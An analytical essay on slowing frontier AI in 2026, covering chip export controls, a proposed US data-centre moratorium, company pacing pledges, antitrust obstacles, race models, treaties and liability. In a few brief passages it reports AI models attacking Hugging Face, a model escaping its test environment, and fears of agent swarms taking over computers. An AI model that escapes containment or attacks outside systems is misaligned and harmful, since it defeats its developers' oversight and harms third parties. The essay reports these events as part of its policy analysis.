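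Selling the chips is legal inside China, so American officials had to stop the trade without help from the buyers' government. Under a treaty that both countries wanted to keep, the officials would have that help. For buyers of smuggled chips, the ban acted more like a heavy tax. Smuggled chips can cost 1.5 to 2 times as much as legal ones, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets between half and two-thirds as many.

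The other responses were mostly legal. One was to buy chips before the rules changed. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, about 220,000 H100-equivalents, between the chip's introduction in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. Many of these chips probably went straight into use, but any company that expected a ban had good reason to order extra. But stockpiles lose their value quickly. The capacity of the world's largest data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a stockpile that could fill today's largest data centre would fill only an eighth of the largest one in 21 months.

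Developers can also get more out of each chip. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts" design, which activates only the parts of the model needed for a particular question. Hindustan Times' *America’s AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* describes this focus on efficiency as partly a response to the American restrictions. Moonshot AI says the design of its Kimi K3 model gets 2.5 times as much out of the same compute. If methods normally improve threefold a year, that is about ten months of progress.

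Moonshot published the model and a technical report, so its American competitors can use the same ideas on far more chips. Efficient methods may therefore do little to close the gap between China and the United States. They are a bigger problem for a compute cap like MIRI's.

A third response is to make chips at home. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, trained its GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*. It is less clear whether DeepSeek trained its V4 model, released in April 2026, on Huawei hardware. Cunningham's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines that question. Chinese-made chips already run some popular finished models and are beginning to train new ones, according to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*.

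Huawei cannot make nearly enough chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's 2026 output to provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Its main shortage is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI projects that by 2028 Nvidia will have about 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei can get from Chinese suppliers, and will get nine times as much computing power out of each gigabyte. Huawei's output would then provide about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of memory, it would reach only about 11%.

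Chinese factories also waste more chips. *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two* (Heffernan, 2026) estimates that at SMIC, China's main chip foundry, about 26% of the chips made with its 7-nanometre process work, compared with 90% at TSMC. SMIC therefore has to make about three and a half times as many chips as TSMC to get the same number of working ones. Electricity is much less of a problem. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports that Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per watt as Chinese ones. China has enough power to make up for some of that difference.

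The last response is to rent chips in other countries, which American rules generally allowed until November. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* reports an Institute for Progress estimate that China had access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in this way in 2026 and would have 2.8 million by the end of 2027, nearly a third of all the compute available to it. The new rule is aimed at this growth, and its effect will depend on whether data centres in Malaysia or Brazil find out who really owns their customers.

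### Did the controls slow China or make it independent?

Supporters of the controls point to the chips that China would otherwise have bought. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make at home until 2028 or 2029. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* puts the construction cost of a 400-megawatt data centre at about $2.4 billion in China and $4 billion in America, but Huawei's equipment costs more and uses much more power. It concludes that unlimited Chinese access to the H200 would make the race in raw performance extremely close.

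By the formula above, a fourfold increase in compute would gain China about six months, nearly the whole gap that the Institute for Progress measured. This is probably the most the controls have achieved, because distillation already makes up for part of the shortage.

Some of the shortage would also exist without any controls. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the largest American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI, and the main Chinese ones about $102 billion. But Chinese companies may be spending less partly because they cannot buy the chips they want, so subtracting the difference in spending would not reliably isolate the effect of the controls.

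Critics argue that the controls created a protected market for Huawei. Nvidia opposed the Diffusion Rule, and other companies and some lawmakers warned that it would drive customers to Chinese suppliers. Something similar has happened within China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2026 that the company had "really largely conceded" the market there. Hugging Face suggests that the spread of Chinese chips and efficient downloadable models could eventually put China at the centre of global AI.

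Both sides could be right, since a policy can reduce China's compute now and strengthen its chip industry later. It is harder to tell how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. China was building up its own chip industry years before the AI boom. It also restricted imports of the H20 just after the United States had allowed them again, and its regulators told new state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips, Heffernan reports. Turning down chips it could buy shows that China wants independence for its own sake, but that desire may have grown so strong because the United States had already cut off supplies several times.

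So far there is better evidence that the controls slowed China than that they made it independent. The Institute for Progress expected about 65% of the compute available to China in 2027 to come from American-designed chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* adds that the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented, so developers prefer Western chips when they can get them. The controls may harm American policy later, if Huawei solves its memory problem and Washington can no longer threaten to withhold anything China needs.

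### A halt on new data centres

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, S. 4214, would limit compute inside the United States as well. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it in March 2026 after announcing it with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. It would ban companies from building new AI data centres or upgrading existing ones. The ban would take effect the day the bill became law and would apply to partly built projects.

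The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) has two tests for an AI data centre. A site counts if a company uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It also counts if it can draw more than 20 megawatts and has either server racks that use a very large amount of power or liquid cooling. Twenty megawatts can power roughly 20,000 H100s, which could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about four months. The second test would probably also cover some large scientific supercomputers that do little AI work.

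Existing data centres could keep running, so the bill would not stop anyone from training a model. If Horinger's 81,000 H100-equivalents are 7% of Colossus 2's total, Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million. At half of capacity, it could complete a 10²⁷ FLOP run, a thousand times MIRI's proposed cap, in about 20 days. Whether capacity could still grow depends on what "upgrading" means, which the bill also leaves undefined. If replacing old chips with new ones is not an upgrade, companies could increase their compute for years without constructing anything.

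The companies that already own data centres would benefit from the halt. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held about 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. With no new American supply, they could charge more for their compute or keep it for their own research. A start-up without data centres would have to rent from its competitors.

The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws requiring the federal government to approve AI products before release and ensuring that the economic gains benefited workers, with policies to prevent AI from displacing jobs. The laws would also have to prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills, worsening climate change or receiving subsidies. New data centres would have to create union jobs, and surrounding communities could reject them.

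None of these conditions covers models that a company trains and keeps for internal use, so OpenAI's July prototype would not have needed approval. Congress could meet every condition and still leave a developer free to build superintelligence for its own use.

The new laws would also have to state explicitly that they end the moratorium. This avoids a weakness of the Sanders–Casar bill, which would let a president end its pause by declaring a new department ready. It also makes the moratorium very hard to lift. Congress could repeal it whether or not the conditions are met, but 41 senators could block a repeal with a filibuster. A member of Congress who thinks the moratorium is worse than the risk from AI would therefore have little reason to vote for it in the hope of trading it away later.

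Enforcement is the least developed part of the bill. The Energy Secretary could issue subpoenas, inspect sites and refuse future permits, but the bill sets no fine for violating it. The lack of a fine may matter less than it would for secret research, because a company would struggle to hide a construction site that needs its own substation.

### Where the construction goes

By March 2026, more than 100 communities had enacted moratoria on data centres and 12 states were considering statewide ones, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026). There seems to be no public count of where the blocked projects went, so it is unclear how much construction the moratoria prevented and how much they moved elsewhere.

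Local restrictions on data centres probably moved most of the construction elsewhere. A company that trains a model needs land, power and a fast connection, and it rarely matters which county they are in. A town that objects to noise or higher electricity bills gets what it wants when the project moves, but the country ends up with about as much compute as it would have had otherwise, perhaps a few months later.

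A national moratorium would push construction abroad, which section 4 of the bill is meant to prevent. The Commerce Secretary would have to prohibit exports of chips, computers, networking equipment and data storage for AI data centres in any country without laws "comparable" to those that would end the American moratorium. *Section by Section*, the sponsors' summary, says the aim is to "promote global AI safety coordination". The summary describes the ban as covering only hardware of American origin, but the bill's definition does not mention origin. The bill has no exception for allies, so a British university could not import a rack of Nvidia chips for large-scale training until Parliament had passed the required laws.

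This gives other governments a reason to copy the laws. Suppose a country would gain $10 billion a year from data centres full of American chips, and the laws would cost it $3 billion a year. If Chinese chips would bring it only $4 billion, it would pass the laws and be $3 billion better off. If Huawei's chips improved enough to bring it $8 billion, the country would refuse. Huawei currently makes too few chips to supply many countries, so the offer would be attractive, but less so if Chinese production caught up.

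However, the bill rewards countries for adopting the safeguards without requiring them to halt construction. A country that passed comparable laws could build as many data centres as it liked while construction in the United States was frozen, and Nvidia would have many chips to sell it. The first country to qualify could attract much of the construction that the moratorium had stopped. Because the safeguards apply only to products on release, developers could then train larger models there than in the United States.

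## The 2026 pledges to slow down, and why developers and states race

By December 2026 several leading AI companies had promised to slow down, although no law required it. Their promises followed *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter published on 28 July by 1,134 people who worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. They included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter.

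The signatories wanted governments to have the means for a slowdown ready in case they needed them, but the letter did not ask anyone to slow down yet. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz endorsed the full text and called the letter the most important of its kind in years. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that no company could risk slowing down alone, the same problem the two developers faced in the earlier example.

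### What each company committed to

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to slow the rate at which they make models more capable. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its own successors, and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over computers across the internet. He thought a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

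The essay proposes three steps. Anthropic committed itself only to the first, giving outside evaluators lasting access to its systems, much like an employee's. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. The third is an agreement with authoritarian states. Amodei did not propose to stop training models at any stage.

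Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis all endorsed the essay within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*), but they promised very different amounts. Altman said OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access" (TheWrap). Hassabis said the direction was right and the details needed work. Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could keep new capabilities from the public (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*). Under Musk's version, a company could build superintelligence as fast as before, as long as it didn't sell it.

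Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. He argued that companies already have a strong incentive to fix their models, because customers will not buy a dangerous product. That may be true of faults customers can see, but the incentive is much weaker for an accident inside a company's own laboratory that mostly harms other people.

On 29 September Musk, Zuckerberg, Amodei and executives from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, companies are to set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee all three. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court, and none of the four measures limits how fast a company may train its models.

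### What they have done since

Anthropic has gone furthest. In October it gave six METR staff employee-like access, and it can require narrow redactions to their reports but cannot veto them, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and temporarily stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public. Amodei said the delay had freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in the company's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

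On 30 November Amodei added a pledge that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making future models more capable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wants a law imposing a similar wait on every frontier company, initially for 60 to 90 days.

Such a wait limits how many times a year one generation of models can help to build the next. A 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, and a wait of 60 to 90 days allows at most four to six. No developer is producing new generations every two weeks, so for now Anthropic's rule delays each of its models by a few days. The rule would start to matter if AI could design and train its own successor within weeks, which is the situation that worries Amodei, but 14 days would then give people very little time to check each model. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how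 much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations might separate the start of full self-improvement from a critical level of capability. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by 84 days.

Anthropic can also drop the rule at any time. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, and he thinks self-regulation is not enough.

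OpenAI has paused training more than once. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company had paused frontier training after a model escaped its test environment. According to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, the pause extended to work on Astra, but OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, so the pause on Astra cannot have lasted long. OpenAI writes in *People must remain in control of the future* that in September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, at "a real competitive cost".

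OpenAI's evaluators have less access than Altman promised. In November the company signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's team of six will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

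The assessors' tasks are a bigger limitation if the aim is to slow a race. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each group will examine, such as whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. None of the groups is assigned to check how fast OpenAI is making its models more capable. Anthropic might slow down if it knew that OpenAI was slowing down too, but it won't learn that from these reports.

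OpenAI has begun to publish its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, as one way to track the pace of progress. A model with a perplexity of 8 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones, so a lower figure is better. OpenAI proposes requiring developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing successive thresholds, with perplexity as one of the tests. Rivals could compare their progress this way if they all measured perplexity on the same secret text. A company that chose its own text could make its progress look slower or faster than it was.

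### Whether pacing protects the leaders

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they did not, everyone would know the proposal was a bid for regulatory capture, in which a company gets the state to write rules that favour it. Other critics similarly argued that rules designed around the leading companies would make it harder for smaller competitors to grow.

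It is reasonable to suspect that companies would agree to slow down to save money. Suppose two companies each spend $20 billion a year on training, mostly to keep up with each other. If both cut their spending in half, each saves $10 billion and neither loses customers to the other, but customers get worse models than they would have had. Two companies that sincerely feared AI would cut back in the same way, so an outsider cannot tell from the slowdown alone whether the motive is fear or savings.

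Amodei answers that the law should cover only frontier companies. A start-up well behind the leaders could then train at full speed while they waited, which would shrink their advantage. This is a good answer for most small companies, but a weaker one for the few that might overtake Anthropic, because they would lose the exemption at about the time they became a threat. Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm even if they obey the new rules, which a company that only wanted protection would not ask for.

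By Sacks's own test, the companies deserve some credit. Anthropic delayed a training run and OpenAI paused its most capable models, although no law required either step. But both measures were short, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, so a reputation for caution may have been worth some lost time.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree

The second of Amodei's steps may be illegal without the government's help. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But they treat a few kinds as illegal whatever their effects, including agreements whose only purpose is to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that a court could put a promise to slow AI development in that category, and that good safety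 reasons would then be unlikely to make it legal.

The Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). A society of engineers had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price because it said cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that the society could not defend the rule by arguing that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument, though they could point to far worse dangers.

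How the companies describe an agreement could decide an antitrust case over it. They would be legally safer if they shared safety research and each set its own timetable, even if this delayed everyone's releases. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have limited their options by talking about a slowdown instead of safety protocols, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees. He argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run, so competition law should protect such agreements.

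Regulators fear agreements like the one for which the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion. The carmakers had worked together legally on technology to clean exhaust fumes, but then agreed not to clean them any better than the law required. That agreement capped quality, whereas a safety standard would have set a minimum. A pacing agreement would do both, since it would require more precautions and also limit the quality of what customers are buying.

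*Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that American AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption from antitrust law. Officials have been unsympathetic. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". The head of the Justice Department's antitrust division offered to meet any concerned laboratory and pointed to a 2014 policy that lets companies share information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that this policy covers technical threats and does not settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development.

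Customers suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google accused the companies on 21 September of making an illegal agreement that may have harmed paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The plaintiffs will need more evidence than the four executives' matching statements, because the Supreme Court held in 2007 that similar conduct does not by itself show an agreement. Still, plaintiffs who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses, so a company's lawyers have good reason to keep it from discussing timetables with a rival.

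Competition law thus lets a company slow down alone, which is when it is least likely to want to, but makes it risky to slow down in exchange for the same promise from a competitor. A statute ordering every frontier developer to wait would avoid this problem, because the companies could comply without making an agreement with each other.

### A race in which teams choose their own risk

In the earlier example of two developers, the risk of catastrophe depended only on whether each decided to build. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known formal model of an AI race. In it, the developers choose the level of risk themselves.

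In one model of the race, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c − s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI does not cause a disaster. If there is a disaster, every team gets a payoff of 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Losing is therefore as good as winning when *e* = 0 and as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

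Suppose team A has a capability of 0.6, team B has 0.4, enmity is 0.5, and both teams know all this. If A takes every precaution, its score is 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. B can win with a safety level just under 0.8, which gives it a payoff of nearly 0.8. Letting A win would give B only 0.5, so B cuts its precautions, and A has to cut its own to stay ahead.

The cutting stops when A's safety level is 0.4. To win, B would now have to go below 0.2, for a payoff of less than 0.2. If it lets A win, it has a 40% chance of getting 0.5, which is worth exactly 0.2. B therefore gives up, and A wins with a 60% risk of disaster, although A was the better team all along and a disaster would cost both of them everything. In general,

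*winner's safety = lead over the next team ÷ enmity*

up to a maximum of 1. If enmity rises to 1, the risk in the example rises to 80%. If enmity falls to 0.2, A can afford every precaution.

Extra teams make the race more dangerous because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the top team's average lead over the second is one-third with two teams and one-sixth with five. The table gives the average risk of disaster in the model.

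| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Everyone knows every team's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know one another's progress. A team that doesn't know where anyone stands is certain to lose some safety by cutting a precaution, but only slightly improves its chance of winning. But if it knows a rival is just ahead, it can win with a small cut, and the rival has to respond. On this model, OpenAI's decision to publish its perplexity scores could intensify the race by showing competitors how close they are.

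But the teams in the model cannot see each other's precautions or make promises about them. If A and B could both commit to a safety level of 1, A would still win, and the payoffs would be 1 for A and 0.5 for B, compared with 0.4 and 0.2 in the race. Both would sign such a deal, but B would then be tempted to break it, because it could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Evaluators could therefore help most by reporting how careful each company is, and governments by penalising companies that break their commitments.

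Amodei disputes the model's assumption that precautions always slow a team down. He thinks there is also a "race to the top", because careful companies attract better staff, and he tells new recruits to let the employers they rejected know which of Anthropic's safety practices persuaded them. If safety helped a team to win, the leader would not have to cut it so much. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this advice to recruits but suspects that some candidates mention safety because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. He also objects that a company has to race towards superintelligence to lead others, which speeds them up as well.

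The model also assumes a single contest in which the first team wins everything. If several companies can sell similar AI systems for years, as they do now, a company loses much less by coming second and is under less pressure to cut precautions. That pressure would be closer to the model's if the first company to automate AI research could widen its lead over the rest.

### When penalties help and when they do harm

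The Anh Han, Luís Moniz Pereira, Tom Lenaerts and Francisco Santos asked in *To Regulate or Not* (2020) when a race needs a regulator. In their model, developers are either careful or reckless, and over time they copy whoever is doing better. Reckless developers work faster but may suffer a setback that wipes out their gains.

Suppose recklessness doubles a developer's speed and the race is short, with a large prize. If nothing goes wrong, two reckless developers earn twice as much a year as two careful ones, so they do better on average as long as the chance of a setback is below 50%. In that range, enforcing caution would make everyone worse off. Between 50% and about 83%, regulation helps, because developers would all do better if they were all careful, but a reckless one can still beat a careful one to the prize. Above about 83%, recklessness is so unprofitable that developers become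 careful without regulation.

These thresholds should not guide policy on superintelligence. In the basic model, a setback destroys only the reckless developer's own winnings, so a 40% chance of one can be a reasonable gamble, as it can be for a drug company whose product may fail. If the setback could kill people who never took part in the race, the risk worth taking would be far lower. But the models support the more general claim that a penalty does harm when it stops developers from taking worthwhile risks, and a regulator who cannot measure the risk will sometimes impose such a penalty.

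The same researchers compared penalties with rewards in a 2021 paper. Penalties that slow reckless developers help when the risk is high, but they reduce useful innovation when the risk is low. Rewards that speed up careful developers don't have that drawback, though somebody has to pay for them. *Voluntary Safety Commitments Provide an Escape from Over-Regulation in AI Development* (2022) found a third method that worked across all the short races they studied. Under this method, developers choose whether to make a binding promise to be careful, and a regulator punishes only those who break it.

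The 2026 pledges are voluntary, as in this scheme, but they carry no penalty for breaking them, so the model gives little reason to expect them to last. A regulator could add a penalty fairly easily, for example by fining a signatory of the White House Accord that dismissed its outside auditor. But some companies might then refuse to sign.

There is little evidence about how real people behave in such races. The closest may come from Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game in which participants run AI companies and governments. Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues described 43 sessions in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Players often negotiated international agreements, which often came under strain. The sessions were not a controlled experiment, and players may race because they think that is the game's purpose.

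### What a pause by one country would gain

Governments have similar incentives to companies, and no higher authority can enforce a bargain between governments. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty that caps training compute, estimate that the United States would gain about six months by pausing alone.

The estimate follows from the size of the American lead. Suppose American developers are 12 months from building a dangerous system, and Chinese developers are six months behind and moving at the same speed. If only the Americans stop, the Chinese will build one in 18 months, so the pause delays the danger by six months. On general tests, the best Chinese models trail by about three months. With a lead of that size, the pause would delay the danger by three months.

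Six months could be too low, because Chinese companies have partly compensated for their shortage of chips by copying American models. They could keep copying existing models for the first six months. After that there would be nothing more advanced to copy, and if they then moved at two-thirds of their earlier speed, the last 12 months of progress would take 18. The danger would arrive after 24 months, and the pause would have gained a year. On the other hand, the theft of the best American model's weights could erase the whole lead in a day, and some American researchers might move to countries that were still building.

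Amodei argues that if American companies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will pull ahead and endanger American security. He therefore wants to lengthen the lead through tighter chip controls and measures against copying, and use the extra time for safety. The plan is consistent for the United States, but it gives China very little reason to take part, because China would accept limits on its research while the United States continued to deny it chips.

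### Why states would join an agreement, and why they would leave

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty between China and the members of NATO, similar to the one that Scher and colleagues drafted. Finke pessimistically assumes that no signatory can switch off another's chips. Governments would then obey mainly because breaking the treaty would damage their reputation. Reputation matters to a state that depends on trade, but might matter much less to one that expects superintelligence to make it rich without trading partners.

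States have accepted burdensome obligations when they were frightened enough. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would end in nuclear war at one in three or higher, and governments later agreed to international inspections of their nuclear sites. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate over AI would be about that worried. President Trump's public remarks in 2026 suggest much less fear, so the treaty may have to wait for better evidence of danger or a worse accident.

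A government is also more likely to join a treaty if it can leave. Many treaties let a member withdraw after giving notice, and some require it to explain the extraordinary events that forced it to leave. Finke recommends four months' notice for AI. A country outside the treaty might obtain enough chips to catch up, but the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short, since about 72% of the 86 agreements in one study required at least that much notice.

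Requiring notice also makes leaving less attractive. A country that could quit overnight would gain a head start lasting until the others found out. With four months' warning, they can all prepare to resume together, so the country that leaves first gains little. A government that wanted the head start would do better to cheat in secret while still a member, so the notice period is useful only to the extent that inspections can catch cheating.

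The terms for relaxing the limit also create incentives. If the treaty had a fixed end date, developers who expected it to lapse would spend the last year preparing for a burst of training. A council of experts could instead decide when research was safe, but the signatories might disagree with its judgment, and companies would lobby its members. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found none that specifies conditions under which the whole agreement ends because it has achieved its purpose. Finke suggests that the signatories set up a new organisation and give it a fixed period to write the conditions. Signing before the conditions are known may be easier than agreeing on them first.

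### What governments have agreed so far

Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Beijing described the call as a "Cold War playbook", and that the state-run Global Times saw it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and shut China out of global rule-making. The complaint is partly accurate, since Amodei's plan includes keeping chips from China.

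Even so, when Xi Jinping made a state visit to the United States that September, the two governments took steps to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, according to Amodei, who welcomed both. They did not agree to limit research. A hotline would be useful if agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese company, because Washington could quickly explain that it was an accident. Washington and Moscow agreed on a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests within two months, but they did not agree to limit their missiles until 1972.

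Wider agreements have been weaker. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to alert each other to serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines and no common limit on risk, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta did not sign. Neither did the United States or China, the two leading countries, so the agreement can do little about the race between them.

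On 23 November the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The deadline falls in the same month as the G20 summit at which Burnham hopes to collect signatures for the Manchester Compact.

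## Making developers pay for harm: liability and insurance

Tort law sometimes requires companies to pay when their AI injures somebody, which their pledges do not. A tort is a civil wrong other than a breach of contract, such as careless driving, for which the victim can sue for compensation. Tort liability does not forbid any research, but a developer that expects to pay for harm has a reason to take more care or scale back its work.

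Suppose a laboratory wants to run a test that is worth $2.5 million to it. The test has a 5% chance of causing $100 million of harm to outsiders, and $2 million of extra security would cut the chance to 1%. Under a negligence rule, the laboratory pays for the harm only if it was careless, whereas under strict liability it pays regardless.

| Rule | What the laboratory does | Its expected gain | Outsiders' expected loss |
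|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | Runs the test without the security | $2.5 million | $5 million |
| Negligence | Runs the test with the security | $0.5 million | $1 million |
| Strict liability | Cancels the test | 0 | 0 |

The laboratory under strict liability cancels the test because the security and the remaining risk would together cost it $3 million, more than the test is worth. If the test were worth $10 million, the laboratory would buy the security and go ahead. Strict liability can therefore reduce risky research without requiring an official to decide which tests are worth running.

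### When liability works better than regulation

The standard comparison of liability and regulation is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the economist Steven Shavell. It considers who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and what each system costs to run.

One argument for liability is that developers understand their models better than a regulator does. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has written detailed proposals for AI liability, argues in an interview (Filan 2024, *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*) that nobody yet knows which steps would make an advanced system safe. A government that doesn't know which precautions to require can still make companies pay for the harm they cause. But developers may also misjudge the risk. A developer that puts the chance of disaster at one in a million will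 take few precautions, even if the true chance is one in a hundred.

Liability is also cheaper to run than regulation in most industries, because courts act only after an accident, while a regulator has to inspect careful firms too. The saving is small for frontier AI, because there are only a few developers to inspect.

The chance of a lawsuit depends on whether victims can identify who harmed them. After the July break-in, Hugging Face could not tell who was responsible until OpenAI came forward. A developer that expects victims to trace only one in four of its accidents back to it has a quarter of the incentive to prevent accidents. Even if victims win in court, a foreign company with no assets in their country may be able to ignore the judgment.

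The injurer's ability to pay is the central problem for AGI research. Shavell concluded that the law should directly constrain activities that seriously endanger health or the environment, and AGI research looks like one of them if its critics are even partly right. Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, also found that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators know too little and injurers sometimes escape paying.

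### When the harm is larger than the company

A 1% chance of a $10 trillion harm has an expected cost of $100 billion. A company worth $1 trillion can lose at most $1 trillion, so it faces an expected cost of only $10 billion.

| Harm, with a 1% chance | Expected cost to the public | Expected cost to a $1 trillion company |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $10 billion |
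| $10 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| $100 trillion | $1 trillion | $10 billion |

Suppose $8 billion of precautions would halve the chance of the $10 trillion harm, saving the public $50 billion. A strictly liable company would save only $5 billion, so it would not buy them. Under a negligence rule it probably would, because a careful company owes nothing and so saves the whole $10 billion. Strict liability therefore loses some of its advantage when the possible harm is enormous. But under a negligence rule, a court has to know that those precautions were the reasonable ones, which is a weakness of that rule.

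The problem is worse for small companies. A start-up worth $1 billion would face an expected cost of $10 million from the same risk, and a large company could try to limit its own losses to a similar level by moving dangerous research into a subsidiary with few assets. Extinction would leave nobody to bring a claim, so liability gives developers no extra reason to avoid it.

### Charging for the catastrophe that did not happen

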